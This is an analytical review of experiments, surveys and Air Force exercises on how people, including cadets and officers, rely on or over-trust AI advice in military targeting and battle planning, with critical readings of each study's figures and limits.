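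Armies often have a second person check for mistakes. Skitka tested this with 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. The second student helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Pairs made about as many errors as people working alone. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no clear difference. Students who were taught about omission and commission errors did better, but they still followed an average of 2.59 of the six instructions that a glance at a gauge would have shown to be wrong, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

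### Targeting and missile planning

The 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman came closer to a commander's work. In it, wrong recommendations did more damage than a plain list of facts. But only 18 people took part, and the list was a safeguard only when the software was right 80 per cent of the time. When accuracy was 60 per cent, people with the list also did worse on the trials where the software was wrong. Restricting a machine to supplying information protects its users from a bad ranking, but they can still be misled if the information is wrong.

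*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment in which people matched missiles to missions with an automated tool. When the experimenters tightened the timing towards the end, participants used the tool significantly more often, but the team found no significant change in how they solved the problem. A planner in a hurry can request more matches and still check each one, so the number of requests measures use better than it measures trust. The time pressure also always came late in the task, when people had had more practice and were perhaps more tired, and either could explain part of the increase.

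### Random advice about whom to strike

Two more recent experiments used a simulated drone strike. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed each participant eight grey images for two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on every image marked the place as holding enemies or civilians. The participant then saw one image again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice was worthless. The participant could change the answer and then chose whether to fire a missile. Each participant did this 12 times without learning whether any answer was right.

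In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants identified the target correctly 72 per cent of the time before the robot gave its answer. When the robot disagreed, they changed their identification in 58 per cent of cases, and their accuracy in the trials with disagreement fell to 54 per cent. In the second, with 423 people online, participants changed their identification in 67 per cent of cases, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. The robot's appearance had little effect on how often people switched. They did so 65 per cent of the time when a machine showed its answer in a text box, and 68 per cent of the time when an animated humanoid talked and gestured. Participants were more reluctant to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, which suggests that they took the task seriously.

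The participants had more reason to defer to the robot than these figures suggest. They had little information and rated their own confidence at about 55 on a scale of 100, and someone that unsure has good reason to defer to a machine that seems competent. They also could not easily have found out that the advice was random. If the robot had been right 90 per cent of the time and the participant 72 per cent, the two would have disagreed in about 32 per cent of trials, or four in 12. The actual robot disagreed in about six, and two extra disagreements in a short session are weak evidence that a machine is useless.

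Skitka's students erred by following the aid despite having reliable gauges in front of them, while Holbrook's participants erred by deferring when they had no way to check. An officer with a blurred picture of a school and no record of the software's past errors is closer to Holbrook's participants. Telling that officer to be more vigilant would achieve little without evidence to check the software against. Holbrook and colleagues say that they did not set out to model how armed forces identify targets. A real targeting staff can usually go back to the imagery when there is time.

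### What a deadline changes

Psychologists have reason to expect time pressure to increase reliance, because people who receive a suggestion tend to start from it and adjust their view with effort, and they stop adjusting sooner when hurried. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), using puzzles in which people applied logical rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Some people saw its advice along with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving a first answer.

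In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. The table gives the averages for three of the groups. The accuracy score gives half marks for a second-best medicine.

| Help from the AI | Accuracy, no clock | Accuracy, clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock | Seconds per puzzle, clock | Bad advice followed, no clock | Bad advice followed, clock |
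|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 59% | 63 | 41 | – | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 74% | 72% | 48 | 39 | 51% | 56% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 75% | 75% | 65 | 56 | 37% | 42% |

"Bad advice" here includes the second-best medicines. The rise from 51 to 56 per cent could have been chance. But the comparison was flawed, because people who had worked against the clock kept hurrying after it disappeared. A second experiment therefore had 316 people work either entirely with the clock or entirely without it. People under the clock followed more bad advice when it came with the puzzle than when they had other kinds of help, and they answered faster. People without the clock showed no such difference.

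The deadline also put little pressure on people, since nothing happened when the countdown reached zero and unaided people lost no accuracy by speeding up. Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey, of the Technical University of Berlin, set tighter limits in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2022). People had either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect an X-ray image of luggage. When the software's advice came before the inspection, time pressure made performance worse with or without the software. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure harmed only the people who had no software. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and people with software mostly did worse than the software would have done alone.

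An earlier experiment had a more favorable result. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Rice and Keller found in 2009 that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and so did worse than the aid. Time pressure suppressed this algorithm aversion, so people complied with the aid and matched or beat its performance. The benefit depends on the aid being reliable, though. In a simulated drone task, people searching for targets also relied more on their aid under time pressure, and their results got worse when the aid was unreliable.

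Time pressure can also reduce reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Time pressure raised reliance in some cases and lowered it in others, depending on the task and on when in the decision the pressure came. This is probably because advice takes time to use. Someone who already has an answer and only a few seconds left may keep it without reading the AI's, while someone who has no answer yet can save time by accepting the AI's.

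Targeting software usually works the second way. The yellow box or ranked list appears before the officer has looked at the building, and approving it is quicker than investigating, so the experiments suggest that time pressure would make officers rely on such software more. That would do harm if the software were less accurate than a hurried officer, which an army can find out only by testing both under the same deadline.

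### Why people check a good system less

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers fly a simple simulator while an automated system monitored the engine for faults. For some volunteers the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between high and low. Volunteers with the constant system noticed about a third of the faults it missed, while those with the varying system noticed about four-fifths. This difference depended on having other tasks to do at the same time, since people whose only job was to watch the engine caught nearly all the faults the system missed.

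Later research mostly agrees with the 1993 result. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Rovira and colleagues likewise found that when their software was wrong, people's accuracy dropped more with the more reliable version. These comparisons don't separate the effect of a high success rate from that of a steady one. The 1993 result suggests that a steady rate alone can lead people to stop checking the system, because nothing reminds them that it fails.

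Checking less is partly sensible, because a long run of correct labels is evidence that the software is reliable. It also need not cancel the benefit of better software. If a program improves from 80 to 95 per cent accuracy, the number of wrong nominations in every 1,000 falls from 200 to 50. The total number of accepted mistakes would then rise only if officers accepted wrong nominations at more than four times the old rate, which is impossible if they already accepted more than a quarter of them.

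Officers can let more mistakes through when a program's accuracy falls and they keep trusting it as before. Suppose, using invented figures, that a program is 80 per cent accurate and officers accept half of its 200 wrong nominations in every 1,000, so 100 mistakes get through. With a better program that is 95 per cent accurate, they relax and accept 80 per cent of the wrong nominations, but only 40 get through. Then snow falls, or the enemy puts out new decoys, and accuracy returns to 80 per cent. Until the officers notice, 160 mistakes get through for every 1,000 nominations, more than with the worse program they distrusted. This sequence of events is realistic for a detector trained on summer imagery.

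### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was small but reliable, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. The meta-analysis is the largest test so far of the idea, often put forward by governments, that human review combines the strengths of people and machines.

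Combining people with AI tended to produce better results than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment covered by the meta-analysis, people classified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. When the same researchers tested the detection of fake hotel reviews, people were correct 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are poor at it overrule the AI at the wrong times. Losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options. The results for tasks such as writing suggested gains, but there were too few of these tasks to be sure.

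People advised by a moderately accurate AI can still do better than either people or the AI alone. In the alien puzzles, the AI alone would have scored 70 per cent, and people alone scored 58 or 59 per cent. People who saw the AI's advice scored between 72 and 75 per cent, depending on when they saw it and whether they were under time pressure.

The meta-analysis covers experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older systems that classified things or gave scores. Trials with doctors show a similar pattern for language models. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it missed most of the improvement it could have given them. A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues found the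 opposite problem, following bad advice, among 44 doctors trained to use AI. Those who received sound advice from a language model scored 85 per cent, and those whose advice contained planted errors in half of the cases scored 73.

Both trials used models that are now several generations old. Current models outperform most people on many more tasks, so the AI is now more often the better partner, and in such cases human-AI combinations tended to do worse than the AI alone. This gives some support to letting machines identify objects without a human check on each one. It doesn't settle the matter, because accuracy scores give a wrongful strike and a missed launcher equal weight.

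### From students to commanders

An experimenter can give two groups identical events and change one thing, which nobody can do in a war. This allowed Skitka to conclude that the aid caused the missed events. The basic tendency does not seem limited to students, since airline pilots with years of experience were fooled by a false fire warning. Its strength in officers is less clear, and some laboratory conditions exaggerate it while others understate it.

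The students in these experiments know little about the task, and people who are unsure of themselves defer more. The students also have little at stake. Swaroop and colleagues offered a $3 bonus to the best performer in each group, while an officer who approves a strike may have to live with the deaths of a family. Both differences suggest that officers would check more carefully. But the machines in these experiments fail often, because a 40-minute session has to include enough failures to study. In the alien puzzles, 40 per cent of the recommendations were bad. An officer may use a program for months without seeing it make a serious mistake, and the evidence about reliability suggests that the officer would then be less watchful than the students.

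People also differ a good deal in how they rely on AI. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first half of a session who would over-rely on the AI in the second half. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Those with a favourable view of AI seemed more at risk of being misled by its guidance. An average from a mixed group of volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to how a particular targeting cell would use AI, especially if the officers who ask to join it are those most enthusiastic about the software. Kahn and colleagues have compared West Point cadets with civilians directly.

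The participants in these experiments mostly resembled the analyst at the screen. They decided alone, within seconds or minutes, whether a gauge was in the red or a place held enemies, whereas a commander works through a staff and may spend hours choosing between plans. The two-person crews were the closest to a staff, but they had no superior to persuade and no colleague who knew the town.

Experimenters also need correct answers to score participants' judgments, and they have none for questions about proportionality or the risk of a wider war. On those questions, they can measure whether a recommendation changes people's minds, but not whether it makes their judgments better or worse.

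## Experiments with cadets and officers

Kahn and two colleagues gave a short test to cadets training to become officers at the US Military Academy at West Point, and compared the cadets' results with those of civilians of similar age and education. Armies might expect their own people to handle a machine's advice better than the volunteers in most laboratory studies. Before the test, the researchers also saw reasons to expect the opposite, since officers want to decide quickly, know how limited a person is on a fast battlefield, and often lack the technical training to see where a program will fail.

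### Ten aircraft at West Point

The cadets took the test in May 2025. The director of a compulsory course in international relations emailed 529 of them, offering a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points, and 236 completed it. Most needed about 12 minutes. The civilians came from a survey that Horowitz and Kahn had run in nine countries in 2022. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

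Each participant judged whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or enemy by checking the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail against a guide. Five practice rounds had no time limit and gave immediate feedback. Ten real rounds followed, with 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. The first five were easier, and a careful participant could still work out the answer. In the last five, one of the three features was completely hidden, so no participant could be sure.

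In about eight rounds out of nine, participants then received advice. They were told that it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description. Participants could then keep or change their first answer.

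People's judgment is probably better protected when they answer before seeing the AI's analysis than when they see the analysis first, as is usual in targeting software. Answering first seemed to help in this way in the puzzles about medicines for aliens.

### How often they followed wrong advice

To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds with advice from the AI. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent.

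| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials in which the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, share of all easier trials with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |

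The rates in the second row are about twice those in the first because they leave out the trials in which the AI was right, where nobody could follow wrong advice. They come from a regression, a statistical model that here adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge and opinions of AI, and they cover 870 trials. These higher figures are the better measure of how often a mistaken program will mislead people. However, the cadets' figure rests on only about 20 errors, and its margin of error runs from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

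The published switching rates are inconsistent. According to the tables, cadets changed their answers after 14 per cent of all advice, right or wrong, and civilians after 23 per cent, but the text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, and the published figures do not establish its cause. On either set of figures, cadets switched a little more than half as often as civilians, so the comparison between the groups holds.

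### A doubtful count of rejected advice

The cadets seem to have been no better than civilians at accepting good advice. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and Kahn and colleagues conclude from this that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias.

The counts make that conclusion doubtful. If the AI was right in half of the cadets' 516 trials, it gave them correct advice about 258 times. Rejecting it 229 times would mean turning down almost nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe of people who had just been told that a tested system disagreed with them. The count probably includes every trial in which a cadet kept the first answer, even if the AI had agreed with it. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in practice, about 199 of the 229 "rejections" were cases of agreement. That would leave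 about 30 real rejections in about 59 cases where the AI could have corrected a mistake.

This estimate is rough because cadets may have done worse under time pressure than in practice. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine. The experiment is therefore fair evidence about commission errors but very weak evidence about algorithm aversion.

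### Why the cadets did better

The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own answer to anyone else's. The cadets could mostly do the task. They may have resisted wrong advice because they could see that it was wrong, in which case their resistance reflected their eyesight and patience more than their attitude to machines.

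A gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, since someone who gets four of five right may be excellent or may have been lucky. On the other hand, wrong advice can mislead only a person whose first answer was right, and cadets were probably in that position more often.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI explain the difference, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, with about 14 per cent answering both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.28 per cent of the full nine-country sample. They were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits, but also more worried about its dangers and less likely to think it more accurate than people. In the regression, however, neither knowledge of AI nor opinions about it detectably predicted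 who followed wrong advice. The remaining explanations are military training, the selection of people who get into West Point, and other differences between the groups.

The civilians also answered three years before the cadets, in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. They lived in nine countries, while the cadets were at an American academy. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little because recognising an aircraft's tail does not depend on technology. This is a good argument about the task, but it is less convincing about how much people trust an algorithm.

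The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. According to the figures in the text, they switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when it had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when testing was still going on. Whether the adviser was a machine (6.5 per cent) or a person (6.1 per cent) made almost no difference. Civilians hardly distinguished between extensively tested advisers and those still being tested.

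Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated reliance, and it is a sensible habit. But in this experiment the adviser described as "extensively tested" was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets were responding to an on-screen description they could not check. An officer who is told the same thing by a supplier or a headquarters is in a similar position. The habit helps only if somebody has tested the system in conditions like those the officer faces.

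Participants had little at stake because they received the bonus for finishing, regardless of accuracy. The cadets were under 23 on average and had not yet commanded troops as officers. The experiment could not detect omission errors because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of time pressure itself, because nobody did the real rounds untimed.

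### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a much larger survey. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who know a little to be overconfident in it, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as they should.

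Participants changed their answers after 23 per cent of the advice they received. When the advice came from an AI, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI (a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience) changed their answers 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a modest background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. For familiarity alone, which measured things like having heard about AI in the news, the rate rose more steeply, from 19 to 29 per cent, before falling to 22.

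The shape fits the prediction, but the advice was random, so a switch could correct a mistake or introduce one, and no particular rate of switching was right. Whether the switches helped is better evidence. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the switches made by those with little background in AI were corrections, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most background. Few people had that much background, and it was not randomly assigned, so they may also differ from the rest in education or care.

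The description of how well the adviser had been tested mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI more than average. Those who distrusted AI in general took little notice of it. If soldiers are similar, publishing a program's test results may do little to persuade the sceptics in a unit.

Switching was also about three percentage points more common in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both a shorter time limit and hidden features, so the increase cannot be attributed to time pressure alone.

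Horowitz and Kahn tested the general public partly because they saw no reason to expect civilians and military personnel to differ on such a task. In a later experiment at West Point, however, cadets were far better than civilians at identifying the aircraft and followed wrong advice less than half as often. Results from civilians may therefore overstate how easily a wrong label would mislead trained people who can see the evidence.

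### Advice about whose lives to save

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested advice on a moral dilemma with 62 US military cadets. The cadets had first spent three months working with an adviser in a realistic command-post simulation. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Both kinds of adviser helped with the same tasks, such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

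The cadets then read about an imaginary war and chose among five options. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would kill about six million people, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, which would kill about four million. After they had chosen, their adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing all the civilians.

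Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer, including 20 of the 41 advised by the robot and 10 of the 21 advised by the human, just under half of each group. The median choice shifted from sacrificing most of the soldiers to an even balance. The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 changed their answer again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original answer.

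Tossell and colleagues had no control group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they had second thoughts or assumed that the researchers wanted them to. The group advised by a person was also so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference between the robot's influence and the person's. Because the dilemma has no agreed answer, a change of mind cannot be counted as a mistake. A cadet who had not considered the total number of deaths might have been right to reconsider.

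Even so, the result is a problem for the proposal that machines should predict and people should judge what each outcome is worth. That division works as intended if the machine provides only facts and forecasts. If it also recommends a choice, many people may adopt its view of how to weigh soldiers against civilians, and here they did so about as readily as they adopted a human colleague's. Cadets facing the war dilemma had no evidence to check that was comparable to the tail, which the West Point cadets could look at again to hold on to a correct identification.

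By contrast, AI labels did not detectably sway the Australian cadets tested by Dobos and colleagues. But these cadets saw only labels on pictures, with no supporting argument, and had not spent three months working with the system.

### What serving officers want overseen

More experienced personnel have mostly answered questions about AI without having to act on its advice. In October 2023, Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate the officers from whom the armed forces choose their generals and admirals. Most respondents were between 36 and 55 years old.

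Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers assemble imaginary products by choosing each feature at random and ask people to rate them. Comparing many ratings shows how much each feature affects them. The officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. Nine features of the technology varied, including its purpose, precision, degree of autonomy, regulation, and effect on civilian and military deaths. The officers then rated their trust in the technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

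| Feature of the imaginary technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Control shared between person and machine | 0.68 |
| Lowest precision offered | 0.59 |
| Highest precision offered | 0.70 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| Under international regulation | 0.67 |
| Under US regulation | 0.66 |
| Highest number of civilian casualties | 0.47 |

The officers trusted shared control more than either full autonomy or manual operation. They seem to have wanted the machine's help as well as a person's supervision. One wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". They trusted the technology less for strikes than for gathering intelligence or protecting troops, and even less for strikes by a fully autonomous system. There was no clear difference in trust between technology used on the ground, in the air or in space.

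Civilian casualties had the largest effect, but the officers learned the number of casualties before giving their rating, whereas a commander has to decide whether to rely on a system before knowing whom it will help kill. The low score therefore partly reflects the bad outcome. The scenario is also closer to using a weapon on a battlefield than to consulting a program at a headquarters. Lushenko nevertheless presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions and argues that senior officers apply similar standards at every level.

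Younger personnel appear to hold similar views. In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) examined the common assumption that cadets will readily trust AI in war. Kahn and colleagues cite both American surveys as showing that military people can trust AI in theory and still be conservative about how to use and oversee it.

Evidence from other countries is consistent with these findings, though much of it is descriptive. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's own account of the War College survey, notes that earlier studies of Australian and Korean soldiers recorded attitudes without testing what changes them. According to Lushenko, a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues found that senior British officers weighed largely the same factors as the Americans.

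*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, a newer survey by Turunen and Keinonen, covered 134 officers on the Finnish General Staff course in 2023 and 2025, most of them with 10 to 15 years of service. The officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as people stayed involved in decisions. Many would rely on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield if the system had been well tested and they understood how it worked. Some thought AI could give orders to other machines but not to soldiers. Others saw no harm in letting it give an order when only one action was possible.

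The Finnish officers meant different things by keeping people involved. Some wanted a human in the loop, with the last word on each decision. Turunen and Keinonen summarise the general view as "human on the loop", which usually means that the system acts without waiting for approval while a person supervises it and can step in. When a missile is 83 seconds away, such a system could act before anyone has made a decision.

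By autumn 2025 the Finns had become much less willing to restrict AI to routine work. Most now wanted to use it as widely as possible, arguing that limits would give the advantage to an adversary. In the American experiment, however, officers' trust in a technology did not depend on whether China or Russia had adopted it. The two results are compatible, because an officer can want a tool that the enemy has without believing that it works well. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) calls it a serious problem that officers are ready to approve systems they do not trust. Senior officers may also have little choice once political leaders have told them to adopt a system. In that case, the caution they express in a survey is a poor guide to how closely their staffs will check the system's output.

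## Military exercises that compare AI plans with human plans

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three exercises that compared planning by people alone with planning by software or by people using software. The Air Force called the series the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

### Three sprints in Las Vegas

Each DASH lasted two weeks and was held in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. Companies and a team of Air Force programmers wrote planning tools during the event, and air battle managers tried them in a simulated war. Battle managers follow a fight on their screens and direct aircraft and other forces.

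In an April 2025 exercise, American and Canadian crews had to decide what they could and should do about each thing that appeared on the battlefield, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an account from an Air Force public affairs office, reports that the crews decided seven times faster on average with new tools than without them. The crews worked through a scenario without the tools first and then a similar one with them, so practice may explain part of the gain, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

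DASH 2, in July, had the narrower task of choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes 45-minute simulations in which each company's tool gave crews a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. Developers sat beside the battle managers and corrected the software as they went. At the end, crews without the tools competed against crews with them. Researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on the crews' performance and workload, according to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*.

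In DASH 3, held in September, American, British and Canadian personnel and software built by six companies and the Air Force's own team had to produce whole courses of action. The problems included protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship and rerouting aircraft whose home base the enemy had damaged. The main figures come from *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026).

| Exercise | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
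|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Decide which actions are possible and desirable | Crews with tools decided seven times faster | Software errors "on par with human error" |
| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | Software took under 10 seconds and gave 30 times more options than people | Accuracy "on par with human performance" |
| DASH 3 | Produce courses of action | Software took under a minute, people about 19 minutes | Best software 97% viable, people 48% |

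### "On par" and "not necessarily viable"

Days after the Air Force announced the DASH 2 results, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the series, gave reporters a less favorable account. He said people had produced three courses of action in 16 minutes and the software had produced 10 in about eight seconds, but the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that catching subtle errors like this takes more expertise than catching absurd ones.

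Claude and the official account can both be right. The Air Force gave no human error rate for DASH 2, so "on par" could mean that both sides made few errors or that both made many. Even if the error rates are equal, the side that writes more plans will make more errors. If people and software each get 70 per cent of their plans right, a crew that writes three plans will have about one bad plan, while a program that writes 300 will have about 90.

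One company's tool scored about 70 per cent, and officials estimated afterwards that a single change to its algorithm would have raised that above 90. Programmers can often fix a tool's mistakes on one set of problems after studying them, but the tool may make different mistakes on the next set.

The speed figures also differ. Claude's times imply that the software was 120 times faster, while Breaking Defense gets a figure of 400 by comparing the time per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that ran the exercises, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. Ohlund's figure may include work that the others leave out, such as the time people needed to read the options. If so, it is the most useful of the three to a commander, who has to wait for people to read the options as well as for the software to produce them.

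### Where the 97 per cent comes from

The 97 per cent in DASH 3 is the score of the best of several systems, while the 48 per cent is for people in general. Picking the best system inflates the AI score. If seven equally good tools each wrote 30 plans, with an 85 per cent chance of getting each plan right, the top score would average about 93 per cent by luck alone. The Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores or the best human crew's score.

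The 49-point gap is too wide to be due to luck, but the test conditions may explain much of it. Ohlund described these conditions in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them work outside their normal training. Most knew air operations but also had to plan with ships, satellites and jammers. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target, and people forgot or misremembered some of this material under pressure. The company behind the winning tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

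So the comparison was partly a test of how well each side could recall unfamiliar documents, and experts had prepared the software's data beforehand. The software's advantage in recall would still be useful in a war, when staffs also have to absorb unfamiliar documents quickly. But an army can learn little from the comparison about how the tool would perform against experienced planners working with equipment they know, or with data that nobody has had time to clean.

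The Air Force has not published what its judges required of a "viable and tactically valid" plan. If they marked plans against the briefing documents, a system that stored every number would do well. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so organisers announced its effects manually, for example by telling participants that an airfield had closed. A tool that can plan around a closed airfield can still send an infrared weapon into cloud, so the score doesn't show that the developers had fixed the kind of error Claude described.

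Producing courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. If software did all 13 steps, got each right 97 per cent of the time and made its errors independently, about 67 per cent of plans would have no mistakes. People could correct some of the mistakes between steps if they had time to check.

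A plan to strike an air-defence battery can be viable, with enough fuel, the right weapon and a sensible route, and still have only a 30 per cent chance of success because the enemy may have moved the battery or be waiting for the aircraft. The 48 per cent of human plans that passed could have included the best plan of the day, but a pass-or-fail score would not show it. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, warns against relying too heavily on such metrics and recalls Robert McNamara's use of body counts to measure progress in Vietnam.

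### Three hundred answers to one problem

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem, three times as long as a crew took to write three plans from scratch. In practice, the battle manager will look at only the top few plans, so the ranking rule will eliminate the rest.

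Ohlund said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* that the software would increasingly do the sorting. Ohlund uses "human on the loop" to mean that the computer makes and prioritises all the recommendations and a person makes "some final decisions". The human is still in the loop by the usual definition, because the system waits for approval, but has a much smaller part in the decision. This arrangement is also the most exposed to Talbert's triage trap, in which an officer never sees the alternatives.

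A large stock of plans is useful. If the enemy shoots down a tanker aircraft, a crew with a plan that doesn't need it can switch at once. Software can also suggest options that people overlook. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that he would automatically send a reconnaissance plane to investigate something, when a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. But the number of plans means little, because two plans count separately even if they differ only by five minutes in takeoff time.

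Choosing a plan is easier than making one if the chooser can recognise a bad plan quickly. Any battle manager who knows the weapon will reject a plan to use an infrared missile on a cloudy day. But Mucheberger also said that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons, and someone who lacks the training to think of a plan may also be unable to judge it. The most valuable suggestions are therefore often the hardest to check. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-management programmes, wants to keep the tools' tasks narrow enough for operators to have a good idea of what the answer should look like. That makes checking easier, but it also rules out some plans that the operators wouldn't have thought of.

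Planning exercises at the Marine Corps' staff college in 2024 and 2025 suggest that officers turn to AI where they are least able to check it. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) found that students used a language model most in the early analysis of a mission and when filling a role outside their speciality. An artillery officer, for example, was much keener to consult it when playing a logistics planner. This is reasonable, since novices have more to learn from the model than experts do, but they are also less likely to notice its mistakes.

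*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which one team asked a system running GPT-4o for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but needed resources that the team didn't have. The players took 30 minutes to discover this, and even then one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The remark is a clear example of automation bias, because the player had just been shown why the plan would fail. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and newer models may make fewer such errors.

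### Later rounds and other staffs

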